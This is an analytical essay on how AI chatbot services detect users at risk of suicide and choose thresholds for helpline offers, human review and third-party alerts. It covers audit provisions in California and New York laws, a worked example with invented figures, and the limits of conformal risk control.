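An earlier, stronger draft of California's SB 243 would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies would also have had to publish a summary of the audit findings, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Comparing detections with referrals would have shown whether a company acted on the danger it noticed, but only an audit of unflagged conversations could have shown what it missed. The final law dropped the detection reports and the audits. It also limits the annual report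 to "only" the listed items, so a company that had measured its miss rate could publish it only elsewhere.

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, brought audits back into California law in September 2026, with a focus on children. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies must publish annual child-safety risk assessments and submit their products to independent audits. Levy (2026) writes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the audits are meant to determine whether companies comply with the law. An auditor could take that to mean checking that a protocol exists and that staff follow it. Such an audit would catch a negligent company, but Service B in the table could pass it.

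Adam's Law may also discourage companies from improving their detection of self-harm threats. Companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat, and could be liable if they fail to act, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If detection triggers the duty, a company with a weaker detector has to send fewer alerts, so it has fewer chances to incur liability. SB 243 avoids this because its trigger is what the user expresses, whether or not the company notices. Measuring how often a detector misses threats would remove much of the advantage of having a weak one.

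New York's new law on children's chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, bans twelve categories of unsafe features, and the attorney general's office will maintain a portal for complaints (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Complaints do not depend on a company's detector, so they could reveal kinds of missed cases that the company's own searches overlook. They cannot produce a miss rate, because most families never learn what a child told a chatbot.

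### What an outside auditor would need

To estimate both misses and false alarms, an auditor would need access to more than a company's protocol and its count of referrals:

- **Unflagged conversations.** The auditor should draw the sample, and it should include users who never volunteered for research. Each conversation needs its detector score so that the auditor can stratify and reweight.
- **A record of every hand-off.** This should separate helpline numbers, human reviews, alerts and police referrals, and count users as well as messages. It should also include the cases that human reviewers dismissed and the dates on which the company changed a threshold.
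- **Independent clinicians.** They should work from a definition of danger that the auditor fixed in advance, and judge the user's messages without seeing the detector's score or the chatbot's reply.
- **Permission to run test conversations through the live service.** These tests can expose misses without anyone reading private messages, but real users write differently, so the tests cannot replace the random sample.
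- **Some evidence of what happened next.** A service could ask users a day later whether they had contacted anyone, or compare two kinds of hand-off in a randomised trial.
- **The right to publish.** A company should be able to remove personal details from the report but not unwelcome results.

The main objection to these audits is privacy. To find 59 dangerous conversations at a base rate of 0.1%, strangers would have to read about 59,000, nearly all from people who were never in danger and had no reason to expect a reader. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they write. An auditor could reduce the intrusion by reading on the company's premises, keeping no copies, and having no power to report anyone except in types of emergency agreed in advance. Stratified sampling also helps because it finds more missed cases per conversation read.

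## One chatbot service under four threshold rules

An audit can measure how well a threshold works, but the company still has to choose one. This section compares the options for an invented service that handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its detector sorts all the conversations into five bands by score. Suppose for now that the company knows how many dangerous conversations each band contains. The last column assumes a human reviewer spends ten minutes on each conversation.

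| Band | Conversations | Dangerous | Probability of danger | Review time per dangerous case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 25 minutes |
| B | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 1.1 hours |
| C | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 5.6 hours |
| D | 100,000 | 150 | 0.15% | 111 hours |
| E | 887,500 | 50 | 0.006% | 2,958 hours |

### Three rules with a single threshold

Under a capacity rule, the service hands off the 2,500 highest-scoring conversations each week, which is as many as its staff can handle. REACH VET's fixed 0.1% is also a capacity rule. Under the cost rule, the service hands off every conversation whose probability of danger exceeds c/(eH), which is 1% here. Under a miss limit, it makes as few hand-offs as it can while missing no more than 5% of dangerous cases.

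| Rule | Bands handed off | Hand-offs | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (2,500 reviews) | A and B | 2,500 | 50% | 20% |
| Cost (1%) | A to C | 12,500 | 80% | 6.4% |
| Miss limit (5%) | A to D | 112,500 | 95% | 0.84% |

Every row has the same detector and users. The rule that does the most good depends on how much harm a hand-off prevents in a dangerous case, compared with the burden c of making one.

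| Harm averted per dangerous case (eH) | Net gain, A and B | Net gain, A to C | Net gain, A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10c | 2,500c | −4,500c | −103,000c |
| 100c | 47,500c | 67,500c | −17,500c |
| 1,000c | 497,500c | 787,500c | 837,500c |

Each rule performs best in one row, so a company that picks a rule has in effect picked a row. Readers can infer the values behind a rule from its threshold, which sets how many false alarms count as much as one missed case.

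A company that hands off band B but not band C is in effect treating a missed case as between 6 and 32 times as bad as a false alarm. It may never have chosen that ratio, which follows from its staffing budget. Reading band C as well would take about 42 more full-time reviewers. The company may have good reasons not to hire them, but a lack of capacity is not in itself one. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* describes health systems that considered setting thresholds at a fixed percentile of the risk score, such as the 99th or 95th. Such thresholds can hide the same judgement.

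The miss limit implies that a missed case is at least 666 times as bad as a false alarm, since the service accepts 99,850 false alarms in band D to find 150 dangerous conversations. Most people who endorsed a 5% limit would probably be surprised by that ratio, because the limit sounds like a modest safety standard. The limit also doesn't measure what a hand-off achieves, so a company could meet it with hand-offs that help nobody.

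The cost rule makes the trade-off most explicit, since it treats one missed case as equal to 99 false alarms. But someone still has to decide whose costs go into c. If the company counts its reviewers' wages but leaves out users' loss of privacy, the threshold will be too low.

### A separate threshold for each kind of hand-off

The first three rules treat all hand-offs as the same kind, with a single cost. The fourth rule applies the cost rule separately to each kind of hand-off.

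Suppose a dangerous case does 10,000 units of harm if no one helps, and a single helpline offer counts as 1 unit. These figures and the others below are invented. Each e is the share of harm that a step prevents beyond what the milder steps prevent.

| Hand-off | c | e | Threshold | Where the service uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline offer | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | A to D |
| Human reviewer, who can bring in a counsellor | 20 | 20% | 1% | A to C |
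| Telling a third party without the user's agreement | 1,600 | 20% | 80% | A, after review |

Offering the helpline has a low threshold because its downside is so small, even though it prevents less harm than the other steps. Telling a third party prevents as much extra harm as review, but its downside is 80 times as large, so its threshold is 80 times as high.

No band reaches 80% on the detector's score alone, so the third step has to wait for a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer again has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, with errors unrelated to the detector's. In band A, the reviewer would confirm 170 of the 200 dangerous conversations and 15 of the 300 safe ones, so 92% of the confirmed cases would be dangerous. The figure would be 75% in band B and 34% in band C, so only band A would clear the 80% threshold.

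With these figures, the fourth rule has a weekly net gain of about 2.2 million units. If the service used a 1% threshold on the detector's score for all three steps and still told third parties only about confirmed cases, the gain would be about 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from contacting third parties about bands B and C, where the false alarms outweigh the benefit.

The restriction to band A should be a default. A reviewer who finds an explicit plan and a date in a band B conversation has much better evidence than the score, and the threshold applies to the probability after review. The result also depends heavily on how many safe conversations the reviewer clears. If the reviewer clears only 70% of those in band A, 65% of confirmed cases are dangerous and the service should not tell a third party on that basis at all. The threshold also depends on who the third party is.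 For a contact the user chose in advance, c might be 400, which lowers the threshold to 20%, and confirmed cases from bands B and C would qualify too.

### When helpline offers drive users away

The helpline row is the least certain. Offering a helpline can avert harm only if it changes what the user does, and the evidence that it does is poor. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep.

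The sample was small and came from people who were mostly satisfied with AI support. Only four said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Even if all 53 had received an offer, the true share who call could be as high as 5.5%. But even if 5% of users in danger call and each call averts half of the harm, e is only 2.5%, the threshold rises to 0.4%, and band D no longer qualifies.

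Repetition can also raise c. In the interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user avoided the 988 crisis line because they feared a police welfare check, and another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor. A third was angry at the time but later thought ChatGPT had been right, and noted that the local crisis centre was only ten minutes away. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that scripted referrals can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person more isolated. If annoyance and lost trust raise the average value of c from 1 unit to more than 1.5, band D no longer qualifies for an offer, even with e at 10%.

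People in the most danger may be the hardest to persuade. Nepal and colleagues cite research on "help negation", in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. In their own test, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the user's tenth refusal.

The fourth rule fails here because it treats each offer as a separate decision. Someone who talks to the chatbot every night about feeling hopeless could get the same phone number every night. The service should count offers per user, and could switch to a small permanent link after one or two. If the link's downside is a tenth of a unit, its threshold is 0.04% even with e at 2.5%, so band D qualifies again. The chatbot could then help the user decide whom to contact and what to say. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 20% of respondents went on to seek professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative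 or other peer, though the survey cannot show that the chatbot caused this.

### Conformal risk control

The comparison so far assumes that the company knows how many dangerous cases lie below each threshold, but in practice it has only a labelled sample. Conformal risk control uses this sample to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that the method works for any detector, however badly calibrated its scores, as long as future cases resemble the labelled ones.

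The method needs a loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Let R be the average loss at some threshold over n labelled cases, B the largest possible loss, and α the limit. The threshold is acceptable if

(n/(n + 1)) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For missed cases, the labelled cases are all dangerous conversations. The loss is 1 if the system misses the conversation and 0 if it hands it off, so B is 1. If the system misses k of the n cases, R is k/n and the condition becomes

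(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The service uses the highest threshold that meets this condition, because that gives the fewest hand-offs. The 1 added to the numerator represents the next dangerous conversation, on the cautious assumption that it will be missed.

With a 5% limit and no misses in the sample, the condition is 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 19. With 18 cases the left side is 1/19, or 5.3%, and the service can guarantee the limit only by handing off every conversation. When 19 labelled cases and one new case are ranked by score, the new case is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions, so it has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of scoring lowest. If the service sets its threshold at the lowest of the 19 labelled scores, this is the chance that it misses the new case. With 99 labelled cases, the service can allow four misses.

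At a base rate of 0.1%, a company would have to label about 19,000 random conversations to find 19 cases. It can't use confirmed alerts instead, because they leave out the cases the detector missed.

The limit also has to apply to dangerous cases alone. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which lung cancer patients needed human review, in a group where 23% died within two years. One rule had a guarantee that covered all patients together. Its predictions included the true outcome for 91% of them, against a target of 90%, yet it released without review 39% of the patients who died. With a separate threshold for deaths, that figure fell to about 2%, but 96% of all patients went to review, largely because the sample contained too few deaths to support a less cautious threshold. Relying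 on a guarantee that covers all cases together is even riskier for a chatbot, because dangerous cases are much rarer.

A limit on misses does not restrict false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used the method to limit how often a monitor missed wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but the monitor raised many false alarms when the limit was strict. The researchers did not test this limit on conversations about suicide.

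### Why the guarantee holds only on average

The 5% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, but the company draws only one, which may be unlucky. If 19 dangerous conversations all happen to be easy to recognise, their lowest score will be too high a threshold. With 19 cases, the chosen threshold has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of dangerous conversations and a 14% chance of missing more than 10%. With 99 cases, the chance of missing more than 10% falls to about 3%, but the chance of missing more than 5% is still close to half.

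Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate below the limit in all but a chosen share of samples. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) report in *When accuracy hides risk* that a company needs at least 45 labelled cases for a 5% limit to hold with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence it needs 59, the same number as in an audit. The stricter version seems the better choice for a crisis service, because the service will use one threshold for months.

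The guarantee also averages over different kinds of dangerous cases. If a tenth of users in danger write in veiled language, a service could miss half of those users, catch everyone else, and still meet the 5% limit. Xiang and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in software that checks videos of gallbladder surgery. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the software either confirms that the anatomy is clearly exposed or prompts the surgeon to verify it. With a standard threshold, set to keep wrong confirmations to 10% on average, the software wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21%) that two of the three expert reviewers had rejected.

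Better detection may not solve this. Xiang and colleagues prove, under a simplified model of how experts vote, that a more accurate system held to the same average limit makes at least as many of its errors on disputed cases. Setting a separate limit for those cases cut wrong confirmations from 8 to 2, but it also cut the share of properly exposed cases that the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. A chatbot company that set a separate miss limit for conversations on which clinicians disagree would probably face a similar trade-off, with many more false alarms. It would also need enough labelled examples of disputed cases, which are only a fraction of an already small number.

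### When users or models change

The proof requires new dangerous conversations to resemble the labelled ones. If a fifth of users in danger start using a code that the detector never recognises, and the rest write as before, the miss rate rises from 5% to 24%, and the company could not detect the rise from the formula.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a limit on the miss rate when users change, but it is too loose to be useful here. It starts from the original limit and adds, for each labelled case, the total variation distance between that case's distribution and the new one, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. With 19 labelled cases and a distance of 0.05 for each, the limit rises from 5% to 100%, though the true miss rate would usually be far lower. They also show how to reweight the labelled cases when the company knows how its users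 have changed, which it seldom will.

A change in the base rate alone is less of a problem. If dangerous conversations become half as common but look the same, the miss limit still holds, because the company set it using only dangerous cases. But the PPV would roughly halve, and the cost rule would need new probabilities.

Updates are a more predictable cause of trouble. A new detector gives different scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. A new chatbot can change what users write, even if the detector stays the same. The company should repeat the procedure with fresh labelled cases after any major update. It should also do so periodically between updates, because users who learn what triggers a hand-off may start to avoid it.

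### When the probabilities are uncertain

The cost rule has a different weakness, which is that it needs to know the probability of danger in each band. Suppose the company is unsure about band C. Its true share of dangerous conversations might be 0.5% or 5%, on either side of the 1% threshold. With eH at 100c, the weekly net gain from handing off the whole band is:

| Dangerous share of band C | Hand off band C | Leave it |
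|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (50 conversations) | −5,000c | 0 |
| 5% (500 conversations) | 40,000c | 0 |

If the company thinks the two shares are equally likely, the average probability is 2.75% and it should hand off the band, for an expected gain of 17,500c. If it knew the true share, it would hand off only when the share was 5%, for an expected gain of 20,000c. Learning the true share is therefore worth up to 2,500c a week.

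Information is worth more when the decision is closer. If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the share is 5%, the average falls to 0.95%, and the cost rule narrowly leaves band C with the chatbot. Learning the true share would then be worth 4,000c a week, because there is a 10% chance that the company is forgoing 40,000c a week.

Reviewing 200 random conversations from band C would nearly settle whether the share of dangerous cases is 0.5% or 5%. Reviewers would expect to find one dangerous case at the lower share and ten at the higher. Reading the conversations would take about 33 hours. Asking a user a clarifying question also gathers information, but only about that conversation.

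A company that follows a capacity rule may never collect this evidence, because its reviewers read only bands A and B. It could reserve 100 of its 2,500 weekly reviews for random conversations from band C. If 3% of those conversations are dangerous, the reviews would find three dangerous cases a week, about 12 fewer than they would have found in band B. Because of this loss, the company should stop sampling once it knows the share. But if the share is 5%, an additional reviewer would find a dangerous case every 3.3 hours, which is a strong argument for hiring one.

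More reading will not help if the uncertainty is about what counts as dangerous. Perhaps 0.5% of band C conversations contain a plan to act, and another 4.5% contain only a passing wish to be dead. Clinicians who agree on every fact could still report either 0.5% or 5%. The company must use the average harm for whichever definition it chooses. If the 4.5% carry almost no risk, the average harm under the broad definition is about a tenth as large, so the threshold rises from 1% to 10% and the company should not hand off band C under either definition. If the passing wishes carry a substantial risk, the company should hand off the band.

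The miss limit is also sensitive to band C, but oddly, finding less danger there can require more hand-offs. If the band contains only 50 dangerous conversations, the service has 750 in total, and the 50 in band E are 6.7% of them. Handing off bands A to D then no longer meets the 5% limit. The service would also have to hand off about a quarter of band E, which is more than 220,000 further conversations.
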